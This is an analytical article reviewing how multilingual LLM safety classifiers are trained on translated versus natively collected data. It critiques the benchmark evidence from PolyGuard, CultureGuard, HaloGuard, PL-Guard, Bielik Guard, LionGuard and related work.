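Even a perfect translation contains only the harms in the original. WildGuardMix leans toward non-violent crime and hate, while the chat logs lean toward sexual material, so a guard trained only on PolyGuard's translations would get relatively few examples of the harmful requests that real users make most often.

This gap has little to do with language, because WildGuardMix covers risks that researchers had listed, while the chat logs record what people actually wanted. English-speaking users may want much the same things, so a better English dataset could close the gap in every language at once.

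Even a better English dataset would probably lack local harms, such as the Korean deposit fraud in Choi and colleagues' benchmark. Translation can also lose harms that depend on local context. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites work by Shukla and colleagues on "composite" harms, which often change meaning in translation. Multilingual safety systems then miss content that is unsafe in its cultural context.

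### Adapting the content before translation

CultureGuard tries to supply some of this local content automatically. Joshi and colleagues started from NVIDIA's English safety dataset and processed it in four stages:

1. **Sorting.** A language model separates culture-bound items from generic ones. A question about how to rob a house is generic. A request for another joke about Jews is culture-bound, because the target of such jokes differs between countries. The model's choices matched GPT-4o's 95% of the time.
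2. **Adapting.** Another model, Mixtral-8x22B, rewrites the culture-bound items in English for each target culture. For India, the request becomes one for jokes about Sardars, a term for Sikh men. Four models then label the result, and the item stays only if the majority label matches the original one.
3. **Translating.** Google Translate translates everything. Joshi and colleagues chose it partly because, unlike language models, it does not refuse to translate harmful text.
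4. **Filtering.** The team translates each item back into English, and an English guard labels both the original and the back-translation. If the labels differ, the item goes. A language model also scores the translation for fluency, accuracy and similar qualities, with a low pass mark.

The final dataset has 386,661 samples in nine languages, including English, and also contains translated jailbreaks that a language model wrote.

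The relabeling in the second stage discards every item whose label changed when the setting changed. Some of these are failed adaptations, but others may be the most informative items, such as a joke that is harmless in one country and an incitement to violence in another. The remaining items cover harms that carry over from American culture with new names. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that harm categories specific to one culture may be missing, and that Mixtral sometimes returned a text unchanged or made only superficial edits. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average.

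Back-translation can also miss translation errors. The German question about laying something down could easily come back into English as "How do I put it down without anyone noticing?" With the dog and the original wording both present, the English guard would classify the prompt as unsafe, and the filter would keep the faulty translation. The filter also discards useful items when the German is good but the back-translation is bad.

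To measure what each stage contributed, the team trained a guard on plain translations and then added the other components one at a time. The table gives F1 scores averaged across languages:

| Training data | Average of eight tests | PolyGuardPrompts (prompts only) | CultureGuard's culture-bound prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translations | 81.7 | 74.9 | 93.0 |
| With cultural adaptation | 82.8 | 78.9 | 94.8 |
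| With jailbreaks as well | 83.1 | 79.4 | 95.0 |
| With quality filtering as well | 84.2 | 79.3 | 95.1 |
| *PolyGuard (Qwen2.5 version), for comparison* | 83.1 | 84.7 | 95.1 |

Cultural adaptation raised the average score by about one point. Joshi and colleagues take this as evidence that adaptation matters, but the pattern of the gains makes that doubtful. The largest gain, four points, was on PolyGuardPrompts, which consists of directly translated English items with no local content. The guard's score on the English part of that test rose almost as much, from 81.1 to 84.8. On RTP-LX, which the team describes as a test of culturally specific toxic content, the average fell by half a point. Perhaps adaptation helps mainly by making the training texts more varied.

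The culture-bound prompts are better evidence. Adaptation raised the average F1 on them by 2.0 points in the eight other languages and by only 0.8 in English, as one would expect if local content helped. But these prompts went through the same adaptation process as the training data. PolyGuard, which had no adapted data, also did just as well on them as the finished CultureGuard model, though it did clearly worse on the culture-bound answers (85.7 compared with 93.5). PolyGuard was one of the four models used to select the adapted items, so its high score on the prompts is partly a result of that selection.

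Quality filtering added another point to the overall average, unlike in PolyGuard, where it helped one version and hurt the other. PolyGuard's filter removes inaccurate translations, while CultureGuard's mainly removes those whose safety label seems to have changed, which Joshi and colleagues consider the more serious error. However, the gains came largely from four outside tests. In three of these (MultiJail, XSafety and Aya Red-teaming), the published F1 and recall figures for languages other than English match a precision of exactly 100%, so the non-English parts contain no safe prompts, and a guard could score higher on them simply by flagging more. Filtering brought no improvement on PolyGuardPrompts, which does contain safe prompts.

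Lemofouet and colleagues describe stronger evidence for filtering translated data. When Paul and colleagues trained a Hindi chat model, 40,000 filtered samples worked as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, or better. They used the same kind of fluency and accuracy scores as CultureGuard, but their model had to write Hindi, not just classify it.

### Asking for natural text

*HaloGuard 1.0* keeps the content unchanged in translation and tries to improve the wording. Its developers generated harmful English prompts and harmless counterparts on the same topics, then had large language models translate both into 46 languages. The instructions for each language specify the script, level of politeness and use of loanwords, and ask for text that a native speaker would write.

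The translating model first labels the tone and formality of the English prompt, then translates it in the same style. It is instructed not to complete the text, make it more formal or otherwise improve it. This seems a sensible way to keep "yo how do i jack a car lol" from becoming a polite question, but the developers did not train a second guard on ordinary translations for comparison, so nobody knows how much the instructions helped.

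Lemofouet and colleagues mention related work by Ge and colleagues, who developed a translation method that aims to preserve toxicity. Ge and colleagues demonstrated it on safety data in Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore, which mixes in words from Malay, Chinese and other languages. Translating only for correctness and fluency would tend to remove what makes such text offensive.

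Natural wording is not enough if the translated data is lopsided. In an early version of *HaloGuard 1.0*, the developers translated only the harmful prompts. The guard learned that text in a non-Latin script is dangerous and confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". They then translated the harmless prompts as well, but much of the problem remained, as the smaller of the two released models shows:

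| Language group | Harmful share of training data | Safe prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 26.7% | 16.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| Arabic, Persian, Urdu | 27.7% | 22.9% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 30.1% | 62.7% |
| Indian languages and Nepali | 28.7% | 68.5% |

The developers attribute the false alarms in the last two groups to a shortage of harmful examples, partly caused by translation models refusing to translate some of them. Their own figures contradict this, because three other groups have even smaller shares of harmful examples and far fewer false alarms. Such a shortage would also be more likely to make a guard miss harmful prompts than flag harmless ones. Poor translations of the harmless prompts could be the cause, since the developers checked the meaning of only the harmful translations.

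### Checking the label again

A developer can have a model relabel each translation instead of copying the original label. In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini translate English prompts into Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish and then label the translations. They dropped any item whose new label differed from the original. This catches some of the errors that label copying lets through, but because GPT-4o-mini does both steps, it may misinterpret a slang term in the same way when translating and when labeling.

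Yang and colleagues also had the model write two looser versions of some prompts. One replaces places, institutions and slang with local ones. The other, the "challenging" version, is supposed to sound so native that it is hard to translate back into English. For each of three languages, a native speaker rated 100 sentences, giving 2 points if both the label and the meaning survived, 1 if only the label did, and 0 if the label changed:

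| Version | Arabic | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.90 |
| Local version | 1.67 | 1.73 | 1.91 |
| Challenging version | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.75 |

The plain Arabic translations were nearly perfect. At most one label in 100 could have changed, because each changed label loses two points. The challenging Arabic sentences lost 68 points out of 200, which could mean 34 changed labels, 68 altered meanings with every label intact, or a mix of the two. Some changes of meaning are intended, such as replacing an American bank with an Egyptian one. Each language had only one volunteer, so it is also unclear how much of the difference between Arabic and Russian comes from the translations and how much from the raters.

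Still, the scores in all three languages are lower for the most native-sounding version than for the plain translation. This complicates efforts to get natural text from an English dataset, because the more freely a model rewrites a prompt, the less certain we can be that the original label still fits.

*CultureGuard* and *MrGuard* also use back-translation, but for nearly opposite purposes. *CultureGuard* removes a text as an error if its safety label changes after back-translation. *MrGuard* treats a text whose meaning changes as a hard example and uses it late in the guard's training, after the easier ones.

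All of these checks depend on a model that handles the target language well, and the check in *HaloGuard 1.0* failed on Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia. A second model compared each harmful translation with the English original and was meant to reject any that had softened or summarized the request. In a trial, it rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that manual review found to be accurate. The developers switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and similar languages. Those translations are now filtered for refusals and endless repetition, but no model checks whether a harmful request is still harmful.

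## What happened when PolyGuard was trained on each kind of data separately?

Kumar and colleagues trained some versions of PolyGuard only on translations and others only on chat logs. The chat-log versions did far worse than the translation versions on PolyGuardPrompts. On other tests, the two larger chat-log versions did about as well as their translation counterparts or better, while the smallest did worse. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of translated and native data in a guard, but the datasets differ in so many other ways that it cannot isolate the effect of translation.

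The team used three base models: Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Ministral with 8 billion, and a smaller model for the version called PolyGuard Smol. It trained each on the WildGuardMix data (1.47 million samples, about 6% of them the English originals), on the chat logs (0.43 million), and on both:

| Base model | Training data | PolyGuardPrompts | Multilingual Bench (F1) | Patronus collection (recall) |
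|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Translated | 84.95 | 74.56 | 79.79 |
| Qwen2.5 | Native | 64.69 | 74.63 | 82.26 |
| Qwen2.5 | Both | 83.79 | 74.88 | 81.27 |
| Ministral | Translated | 84.32 | 73.86 | 77.07 |
| Ministral | Native | 63.11 | 75.35 | 85.76 |
| Ministral | Both | 83.44 | 73.87 | 77.29 |
| Smol | Translated | 82.22 | 69.99 | 74.84 |
| Smol | Native | 59.40 | 65.08 | 72.21 |
| Smol | Both | 80.06 | 70.35 | 78.82 |

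Here are the same results as differences from the version trained only on translations:

| Change | Base model | PolyGuardPrompts | Multilingual Bench | Patronus collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native instead of translated | Qwen2.5 | −20.3 | +0.1 | +2.5 |
| | Ministral | −21.2 | +1.5 | +8.7 |
| | Smol | −22.8 | −4.9 | −2.6 |
| Native added to translated | Qwen2.5 | −1.2 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| | Ministral | −0.9 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
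| | Smol | −2.2 | +0.4 | +4.0 |

The loss of 20 to 23 points on PolyGuardPrompts is much larger than any other difference and appears with all three base models, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller differences are harder to interpret because there was only one run per setting. Removing poor translations helped one version and hurt another, so changes of a point or two may mean little.

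### What the tests contain

PolyGuardPrompts is the test portion of WildGuardMix in 17 languages. About 94% of its 29,000 items are translations, and its only native text is in English.

**Multilingual Bench** combines four datasets, and most of its non-English text is also translated. The last two columns show the F1 of the Qwen2.5 version trained on both kinds of data:

| Dataset | Origin of the non-English text | English | Other languages |
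|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX (toxic passages) | People translated and localized English passages, and wrote some new ones | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | Google Translate | 74.4 | 69.5 |
| XSafety (about 2,800 prompts) | Machine translation, checked by people | 72.1 and 74.9 | 35.3 and 37.1 |
| MultiJail (315 prompts) | Native speakers translated English prompts | 93.9 and 94.0 | 86.4 and 86.3 |

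XSafety and MultiJail have two scores each because Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o label every prompt as safe or unsafe twice, once under Llama Guard 3's policy and once under the Aegis dataset's. The prompts needed labels because they were designed to test chatbots, and a few are harmless in themselves.

The Multilingual Bench average gives equal weight to all 12 scores in the table. Half of them are for English, and eight come from XSafety and MultiJail. A guard could improve a lot on native Thai or Polish text without visibly changing this average.

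The guard's F1 on XSafety halves when the prompts are in languages other than English, but on MultiJail it drops by only about eight points. The other ten guards in the comparison also do worse on XSafety's translations than on its English prompts, most by a wide margin. Problems with the translations or their labels may explain part of the drop on XSafety.

**The Patronus collection** has eight datasets, which Patronus AI had used to show how much harmful text Llama Guard 3 missed. Five are in English: two sets of toxic texts and online comments, real chatbot conversations (ToxicChat), question-and-answer pairs (BeaverTails), and harmful questions (Salad-Data). The other three are in Ukrainian, Thai and Portuguese.

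The Thai set consists of tweets. The Ukrainian set is probably one of those described in *Toxicity detection for non-mainstream languages* by Toloka, a company that pays people online to label data. Toloka describes two ways of building a Ukrainian set from tweets. One was to search for tweets containing words on a list of toxic terms, and use news, fiction and tweets without those words as the harmless examples. The other was to have people label tweets of 5 to 20 words. If the Patronus set came from the keyword search, recall on it would largely measure whether a guard recognizes Ukrainian swear words.

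The Portuguese set and one of the English sets have the same compiler, and some of the Portuguese text may be translated. So two or three of the eight datasets are natively collected and non-English, and they contain social media posts or similar text rather than messages to chatbots.

### The loss on PolyGuardPrompts

The two larger versions trained on chat logs do slightly better on Multilingual Bench, where nearly all the non-English text is translated. They would be expected to do worse there too if guards trained on native text could not cope with translated wording. Kumar and colleagues give only the overall average for these versions, so a gain on the English half could be hiding a loss on the translated half. But that loss would have to be much smaller than 20 points, unless the gain on English were implausibly large.

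The amount of data is another possible cause. The translated set has 3.4 times as many samples as the native set. PolyGuard's standard training makes a single pass over the data in batches of 128, so the model gets about 11,500 updates from the translated set and about 3,400 from the native set. But too little training should hurt on every test, and the larger models did worse only on PolyGuardPrompts. The smaller number of updates may well explain why Smol, which probably learned less from its pretraining, also did worse on the other two groups.

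Unlike the other benchmarks, PolyGuardPrompts shares a source with the translated training data, so both include many jailbreaks and harmless requests that look harmful. The chat logs probably contain fewer such cases, because people typing questions into a chatbot usually aren't trying to write matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. A guard trained on synthetic jailbreaks written directly in German might do nearly as well on PolyGuardPrompts as one trained on translations.

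Part of the gap may not concern harm detection at all. Kumar and colleagues describe the PolyGuardPrompts figure as an average F1, but the 83.79 for the Qwen2.5 version trained on both kinds of data matches the mean of five scores:

- F1 for harm in the prompt
- F1 for harm in the answer
- F1 for refusal
- Overlap between the guard's harm categories for the prompt and the benchmark's
- The same overlap for the answer

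If the other versions' averages cover the same five scores, the Qwen2.5 version trained on chat logs lost about 101 points in total. It could have lost about 20 points on each score, or only 5 on each of the two harm scores and about 30 on each of the other three. A company that wanted to block harmful messages would care much more about the first possibility.

There are reasons to expect large losses on refusal and harm categories. WildGuardMix has thousands of answers that a model generated specifically to comply or refuse, while the chat logs contain only chatbots' ordinary replies. Different labelers also assigned the harm categories in the two sets. If, as seems likely, the benchmark's categories came from the same combination of models as WildGuardMix's, a guard that had learned to reproduce GPT-4o's labels from the chat logs would lose points.

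### The gains on the other tests

Ministral's gain of 8.7 points on the Patronus collection is the best result for native data. That means that out of every 1,000 unsafe items, the version trained on chat logs caught about 87 more than the one trained on translations. But the Patronus score measures only recall, so that version might have flagged more content of every kind, safe or unsafe.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the false positive rate rose from 10% to 25% along with the extra recall. Among 1,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe, the guard would catch about 9 more unsafe messages and wrongly block 135 more safe ones. Most operators would consider that a worse guard, but its Patronus score would still be 8.7 points higher.

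When Kumar and colleagues added WildGuardMix to Ministral's chat logs, recall on the Patronus collection fell from 85.76 to 77.29. Either the translations made the guard worse at recognizing harm, or they made it more cautious about flagging. The recall scores fit both explanations, but the second is plausible because WildGuardMix includes harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, which train a guard not to flag harmless text.

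Multilingual Bench helps somewhat here because it contains safe items. Ministral gained 1.5 points on it with native data, which would be surprising if the guard had begun flagging almost everything. However, XSafety and MultiJail make up two thirds of that average, and most of their prompts are meant to be harmful, so false alarms lower it only slightly. Separate scores for OpenAI's moderation dataset would be more informative, because its policy is relatively permissive and a guard that flags too much would score worse on it.

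The labels also favor the chat logs. GPT-4o labeled all of the chat logs as well as the XSafety and MultiJail prompts, so a guard trained on its judgments has an advantage on 8 of the 12 scores in Multilingual Bench, whether or not its training text is native. The harm labels in the translated data came mostly from the older GPT-4.

Topics may matter too. Sexual content is the most common type of harm in the chat logs, and collections of toxic text usually contain a lot of it. A translated dataset with more sexual content might produce the same gains.

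### Is the mixture more robust?

Kumar and colleagues conclude that guards trained on both kinds of data are more robust across different tests. The results support a weak version of this claim. In nine comparisons (three base models on three groups of tests), the guards trained on the mixture rank first three times and second six times, while the two versions trained on one kind of data each rank last at least three times.

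Avoiding last place is a modest achievement, though. Taking a simple average of the three groups gives the following:

| Base model | Translated | Native | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 79.8 | 73.9 | 80.0 |
| Ministral | 78.4 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| Smol | 75.7 | 65.6 | 76.4 |

This average is crude because it combines different measures, but it shows that the mixture gains little over translations alone. Adding 430,000 conversations slightly lowers Ministral's average. The benefit is clearest for Smol, mostly because its recall on the Patronus collection rises by four points.

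Calling a guard "robust" also implies that it can handle text unlike anything in its training data, which these tests measure poorly. PolyGuardPrompts resembles the translated data. Kumar and colleagues describe the other two groups as somewhat in-distribution with the chat logs, although elsewhere they call the datasets in Multilingual Bench out-of-distribution. If the first description is right, a guard trained on both kinds of data has an advantage on all three groups and would be expected to do reasonably well on them.

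The mixture is also larger than either of its parts, so Kumar and colleagues' results can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of more data. A fair test of variety would compare, say, 430,000 translations, 430,000 native samples, and a mixture of 215,000 of each.

A developer choosing between the published versions still has good reason to prefer the mixture. It scores one or two points lower on PolyGuardPrompts, but it covers real conversations, which most guards have to classify. However, the results don't establish that the benefit comes from native wording.

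### ToxicChat, and the sets in other languages

Kumar and colleagues also compared the mixture with translations alone on each dataset, using Qwen2.5 and Ministral as base models. Adding the chat logs improved Qwen2.5's scores on most datasets, while Ministral's gains and losses were more evenly balanced. Both models gained most on ToxicChat.

The largest benefit of adding native data was on ToxicChat, which is in English, so it didn't reflect better performance in other languages. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to the close match between ToxicChat and the chat logs, which both record real conversations with chatbots. Some of the same conversations may even appear in both, because LMSYS, the research group that released ToxicChat, also released one of the two chat collections used to train PolyGuard.

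A gain on ToxicChat alone could account for the higher averages. Adding native data raised Ministral's average on the Patronus collection by 0.22 points, or about 1.8 points in total across eight datasets. If its recall on ToxicChat rose by 10 points, its recall on the other seven must have fallen by about 8 points in total. For Qwen2.5 the total gain was about 12 points, so a 12-point gain on ToxicChat would mean no net improvement on the other seven.

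Kumar and colleagues do not single out any improvement on the Ukrainian, Thai or Portuguese sets, and none of the three gained as much as ToxicChat. Even with the native data, recall remained low on two of them:

| Guard | Ukrainian | Thai | Portuguese | Average of the five English sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, both kinds of data | 65.2 | 46.5 | 84.3 | 90.8 |
| Ministral, both kinds of data | 55.5 | 35.8 | 80.5 | 89.3 |
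| Smol, both kinds of data | 59.2 | 37.2 | 81.8 | 90.5 |

All three versions missed more than half of the unsafe Thai tweets, even though their training data included about 87,000 Thai samples from WildGuardMix. They did better in Ukrainian, which is not one of PolyGuard's 17 languages. Training on Russian, Polish and Czech may have helped, but the Ukrainian tweets may also be easier to classify, especially if they were chosen by keyword.

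These figures show a gap between the training data and Thai tweets, but the gap could be in subject, style or policy as well as language. Insulting a politician on Twitter is quite different from asking a chatbot for help with a crime. A tweet can also be toxic by the tweet dataset's standard but acceptable under PolyGuard's policy.

Aegis-Defensive, an NVIDIA guard trained on English safety data and inclined to flag doubtful cases, caught 67.3% of the unsafe Thai tweets, far more than any version of PolyGuard. It might be better at detecting Thai insults, but it seems more likely that it simply flags tweets more readily. The test included no safe Thai tweets, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

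The mix of languages in PolyGuard's selection of chat logs is unknown, but English is the most common language in both of the original collections. If English also dominates the selection, the "native data" in this experiment is mostly real English conversations, and the lack of a clear benefit in Thai would be unsurprising.

### A fairer comparison

Researchers could remove some of the confounds using data Kumar and colleagues already have. They could draw as many translated samples as there are chat logs, match the two sets by language, length, harm category and share of unsafe items, and relabel both with GPT-4o. This would remove the differences in size and labeler and reduce the difference in topics, but the difference between machine-written and human-written prompts would remain.

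Separating translation from authorship would take new data. For German, for example, researchers could build four training sets of equal size:

| Training set | Text |
|---|---|
| Native | Prompts that German speakers typed into chatbots |
| Round trip | The same prompts, machine-translated into English and back |
| Translated | Prompts that English speakers typed, on matching topics, machine-translated into German |
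| Mixed | Half native and half translated |

The native and round-trip sets would have the same topics and original authors, so a difference between them would show the effect of translation. Two translations would probably leave stronger traces than one, so the experiment might exaggerate that effect. The difference between the round-trip and translated sets would show whether it matters that German and English speakers ask for different things, though the extra translation would slightly confound the comparison. The mixed set would test Kumar and colleagues' conclusion without using any extra data.

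The same German speakers should label all four sets without seeing any English. In the round-trip set, this would catch prompts that had become harmless in translation. Training each guard several times with different random seeds would show how much results vary by chance. Using more than one base model would show whether the results depend on the model, as Smol's losses suggest they might.

The tests would need both native and translated German prompts from sources that none of the training sets used. They would also need safe items that resemble the unsafe ones, with recall and the false positive rate reported separately for each kind of text. Scores for refusal and harm categories should be separate too.

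Aya Red-teaming, which people wrote directly in eight languages, could supply part of such a test in other languages. It has about 900 prompts in each language, and Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish are among PolyGuard's training languages. The prompts are harmful by design, so the researchers would still have to collect natural, harmless ones.

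## Does locally collected text make a better guard for local use?

Guards built for one country or region usually beat general multilingual guards on tests from that place. Local data may be part of the reason, but most of these guards had other advantages. Often the same team chose the harm categories, labeled the training data and built the test. Also, models wrote or translated much of the "local" data.

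### Polish text written by models

Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025), in *PL-Guard*, trained three models on Polish data and then added translations in two stages. The models were HerBERT, a small Polish model that classifies text but does not write it; Llama Guard 3; and PLLuM, a version of Meta's Llama adapted to Polish. The training data grew as follows:

1. 6,487 prompts and answers in Polish. Llama Guard labeled them first, and people then reviewed and corrected the labels.
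2. The same items plus 8,029 from WildGuardMix, which the team machine-translated.
3. All of these plus 135,497 items from the Polish part of PolyGuard's training data.

The main test has 900 Polish items, 700 of them unsafe. For a second version, the team added between 1 and 20 errors to each item, such as typos, swapped letters and missing Polish accents. The third test is the translated test portion of WildGuardMix. The scores are averages of the F1 for unsafe items and the F1 for safe ones:

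| Model | Training data | Polish test | With misspellings | Translated WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT | Polish | 92.7 | 91.3 | 67.8 |
| | + WildGuardMix | 93.1 | 90.1 | 78.5 |
| | + PolyGuard | 93.5 | 87.9 | 82.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | As released | 84.0 | 75.3 | 78.4 |
| | Polish | 88.9 | 78.2 | 79.4 |
| | + WildGuardMix | 88.6 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
| | + PolyGuard | 93.8 | 81.4 | 83.6 |
| PLLuM | Polish | 81.5 | 72.1 | 39.5 |
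| | + WildGuardMix | 89.1 | 79.4 | 47.8 |
| | + PolyGuard | 92.9 | 74.8 | 69.8 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5) | As released | 92.4 | 88.2 | – |

The effect of adding translated data depends heavily on the model. On the Polish test, the translations raised HerBERT's score by only 0.8 points, or about five of the 900 items. Llama Guard 3 gained nothing from the first batch of translations but about five points from the second. On misspelled text, the translations lowered HerBERT's score by 3.4 points and raised Llama Guard 3's by 3.2.

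**The Polish data in this experiment is not native**, because language models wrote the questions in Polish and other models answered them. Krasnodębska and colleagues acknowledge that real user conversations would have been better. The experiment compares text that models wrote in Polish with text that was mostly written by models in English and then translated, so it reveals little about how either kind of data prepares a guard for the way Polish people type.

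The test items also come from the same batch as the 6,487 training items, which gave all the fine-tuned models an in-distribution advantage. PolyGuard scored 92.4 without that advantage, almost the same as HerBERT trained on the Polish items and clearly better than the other two models trained on them. This result is hard to reconcile with Krasnodębska and colleagues' conclusion that general multilingual guards consistently did worse than small classifiers fine-tuned on Polish. The Ministral version of PolyGuard, which scored 87.1, fits their conclusion better.

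HerBERT did poorly on the translated WildGuardMix test when trained on the Polish items alone. Adding only 8,029 translations raised its score by almost 11 points, which is unsurprising because the translations and the test share an English source. This doesn't prove that translated data generalizes better than Polish data. PolyGuard was trained on 1.91 million samples, and its base model is more than 50 times the size of HerBERT.

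The experiment didn't include a model trained only on translations, so it can't show what the Polish items contributed to the final models. The second batch may also include text that isn't translated, since it is larger than the 86,759 WildGuardMix items PolyGuard has in each language. The extra items could be Polish chat logs, or the team may have counted prompts and answers separately.

The two batches also differ in fluency. One annotator judged 38 of 55 items from the first batch to be highly fluent, compared with 68 of 75 from the second. The second batch helped Llama Guard 3 more, but it was also 17 times as large.

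### Polish text written by people

*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) is a better example of a guard with native data. Its dataset contains 6,885 Polish texts from social media and people's conversations with chatbots. More than 1,500 volunteers gave over 60,000 ratings of these texts through a website. The guard learned to predict the percentage of raters who put a text in each harm category, so a text that 66% of them called hateful had a target of 0.66. In most other datasets, it would simply be labeled hateful.

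The team compared Bielik Guard with other guards on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish chatbot users. One of them was HerBERT-PL-Guard, the HerBERT model from the previous experiment. About 96% of its training data came from the WildGuardMix translations and PolyGuard. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages:

| Guard | Prompts flagged | Confirmed unsafe | False alarms | Precision |
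|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard (0.1 billion parameters) | 85 | 66 | 19 | 77.65% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard (0.1 billion) | 206 | 65 | 141 | 31.55% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 323 | 44 | 279 | 13.62% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion) | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11.36% |

Bielik Guard and HerBERT-PL-Guard found almost the same number of unsafe prompts. Their precision differs because Bielik Guard raised about 6 false alarms per 1,000 prompts, compared with 47 for HerBERT-PL-Guard.

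Two people labeled each flagged prompt as safe or unsafe, and a third settled any disagreement. They judged the prompt separately under each guard's policy. Nobody labeled the prompts that every guard had passed, so the guards' recall is unknown. A guard could have 100% precision by flagging only the five most obviously unsafe prompts and missing the rest.

#### Was it the Polish data?

Wróbel and colleagues argue that their results show the importance of using authentic Polish data rather than translated datasets. But they acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of data quality from the effect of differences between policies.

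Bielik Guard has five categories: hate, vulgar language, sexual content, crime and self-harm. HerBERT-PL-Guard has 14, including defamation, elections and unprofessional advice on subjects such as medicine. Flagging a prompt for a swear word can be correct under Bielik Guard's policy but a false alarm under a policy with no category for vulgar language. Many harmless prompts probably come close to the broader categories, since people often ask chatbots about their health. Judging each guard by its own policy is reasonable, but some policies are harder to apply than others.

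About ten points of Bielik Guard's precision came from its threshold rather than its training data. An earlier version had the same training data but flagged crime more readily, and its precision was 67.27%, or 74 correct flags out of 110. Correcting the threshold cut false alarms from 36 to 19, but it also cut correct flags from 74 to 66. On a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, recall fell from 70.2% to 55.7%. HerBERT-PL-Guard might also have done better with a stricter threshold, but the team ran all the guards with their default settings.

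Finally, Bielik Guard had trained on real chatbot prompts, and the test used them too. Its training data may have reduced false alarms because it included realistic harmless text, rather than because the text was originally written in Polish. Real English prompts, machine-translated into Polish, might have reduced false alarms nearly as much. To test this, the same volunteers could label translated prompts, which would then be used to train Bielik Guard's base model.

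### Forum comments from Singapore

Many people in Singapore speak Singlish, which is based on English and mixes in words from Malay, Tamil and several kinds of Chinese. It has insults that an English dataset is unlikely to contain. One is "ceca", a slur for Indian nationals that comes from the initials of a trade agreement between Singapore and India.

For *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) collected 8.9 million comments from a popular forum and from Reddit pages about Singapore. Because few of the comments were unsafe, they took half of their 138,000 training and test texts from threads on controversial subjects or with offensive words. Three language models labeled the texts, and Foo and Khoo trained their yes-or-no classifier only on those on which all three agreed.

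The successor, *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), uses comments from the same collection, relabeled with newer models, and adds chatbot-style rewrites and some public English data. An OpenAI model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small classifier learns to recognize the embeddings of unsafe texts.

The team tried the same design with different training data:

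| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Public English datasets | 45.3 |
| Comments from Singapore | 80.3 |
| Both | 81.5 |

The local comments were clearly more useful than the English data, and adding the English data to them made little difference. However, this is not a comparison of native and translated data, because the English datasets were not translated. They also covered different subjects, and those in the final training set include posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, titles of pornographic videos, and part of WildGuardMix.

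Tan and colleagues do not give the size of the training sets in this comparison or name the tests behind the averages. If they used the sets from the final version, there were 20,333 local comments and only 3,776 English texts, so some of the 35-point difference could be due to the amount of data.

#### What local comments could and could not do

Llama Guard 3 provides a better comparison. Fine-tuning it on about 31,000 Singlish sentences raised its F1 from 55.2 to 89.8 on the Singlish items in RabakBench, a benchmark that members of the same team built. But the fine-tuning taught the model the team's harm categories as well as Singlish, and RabakBench uses those categories. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on ordinary English texts labeled with the same categories would show how much of the gain came from the language.

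Training on local comments did not guarantee a good result, either. The first LionGuard scored only 58.4 on the same Singlish items, less than OpenAI's moderation service (64.0). LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 with a much smaller training set. Since both versions drew on the same collection of comments, most of the improvement must have come from other changes, such as the labels, the harm categories and the embedding model. Replacing only the embedding model with any of five alternatives lowered the score to between 44.6 and 64.2.

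#### Translating the comments into Tamil

Tan and colleagues did try translation, but they translated the local comments rather than English safety data. They had GPT-4o-mini put the Singlish texts into Malay and Tamil, then tested the resulting classifiers on three Tamil benchmarks:

| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Singlish, plus Malay and Tamil translations | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
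| Tamil translations only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |
| LionGuard 2 (Singlish and English) | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |

Adding machine-translated Tamil text made the classifier worse at Tamil. After reading some of the translations, the team suspected that GPT-4o-mini had either removed the toxicity or misunderstood the context. If the translations kept their original labels, the classifier would have learned to treat many harmless Tamil sentences as unsafe.

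RabakBench's Tamil items are also machine translations, so the problem cannot be explained by a mismatch between translated training text and native test text alone. The embedding model is another possible cause. Every embedding model that Tan and colleagues tried did poorly in Tamil, so the classifier may have had little to learn from.

This is the clearest case of translated data making a guard worse, but Singlish forum insults are unusually hard to translate, much harder than the plain, mostly machine-written requests in WildGuardMix. Human checkers of PolyGuard's translations found that only about 3% of labels changed.

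Translation can also work well when a guard is in use. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which Bell and colleagues translated potentially toxic messages into English and then classified them. In most low-resource languages, this worked better than classifying the original text with a multilingual model. The translations must have preserved enough of the harmful meaning for the English classifier to do better.

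### Tests from Southeast Asia

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, built a benchmark in English and seven languages of Southeast Asia: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. It has three parts, and only one of them consists of natively written text:

- **General.** The team took 600 items from three English safety datasets and put them through Google Translate. Bilingual annotators then made the text more natural and, where appropriate, ruder.
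- **In the wild.** Native speakers chose local subjects, such as festivals and landmarks, and wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them in both English and their own language.
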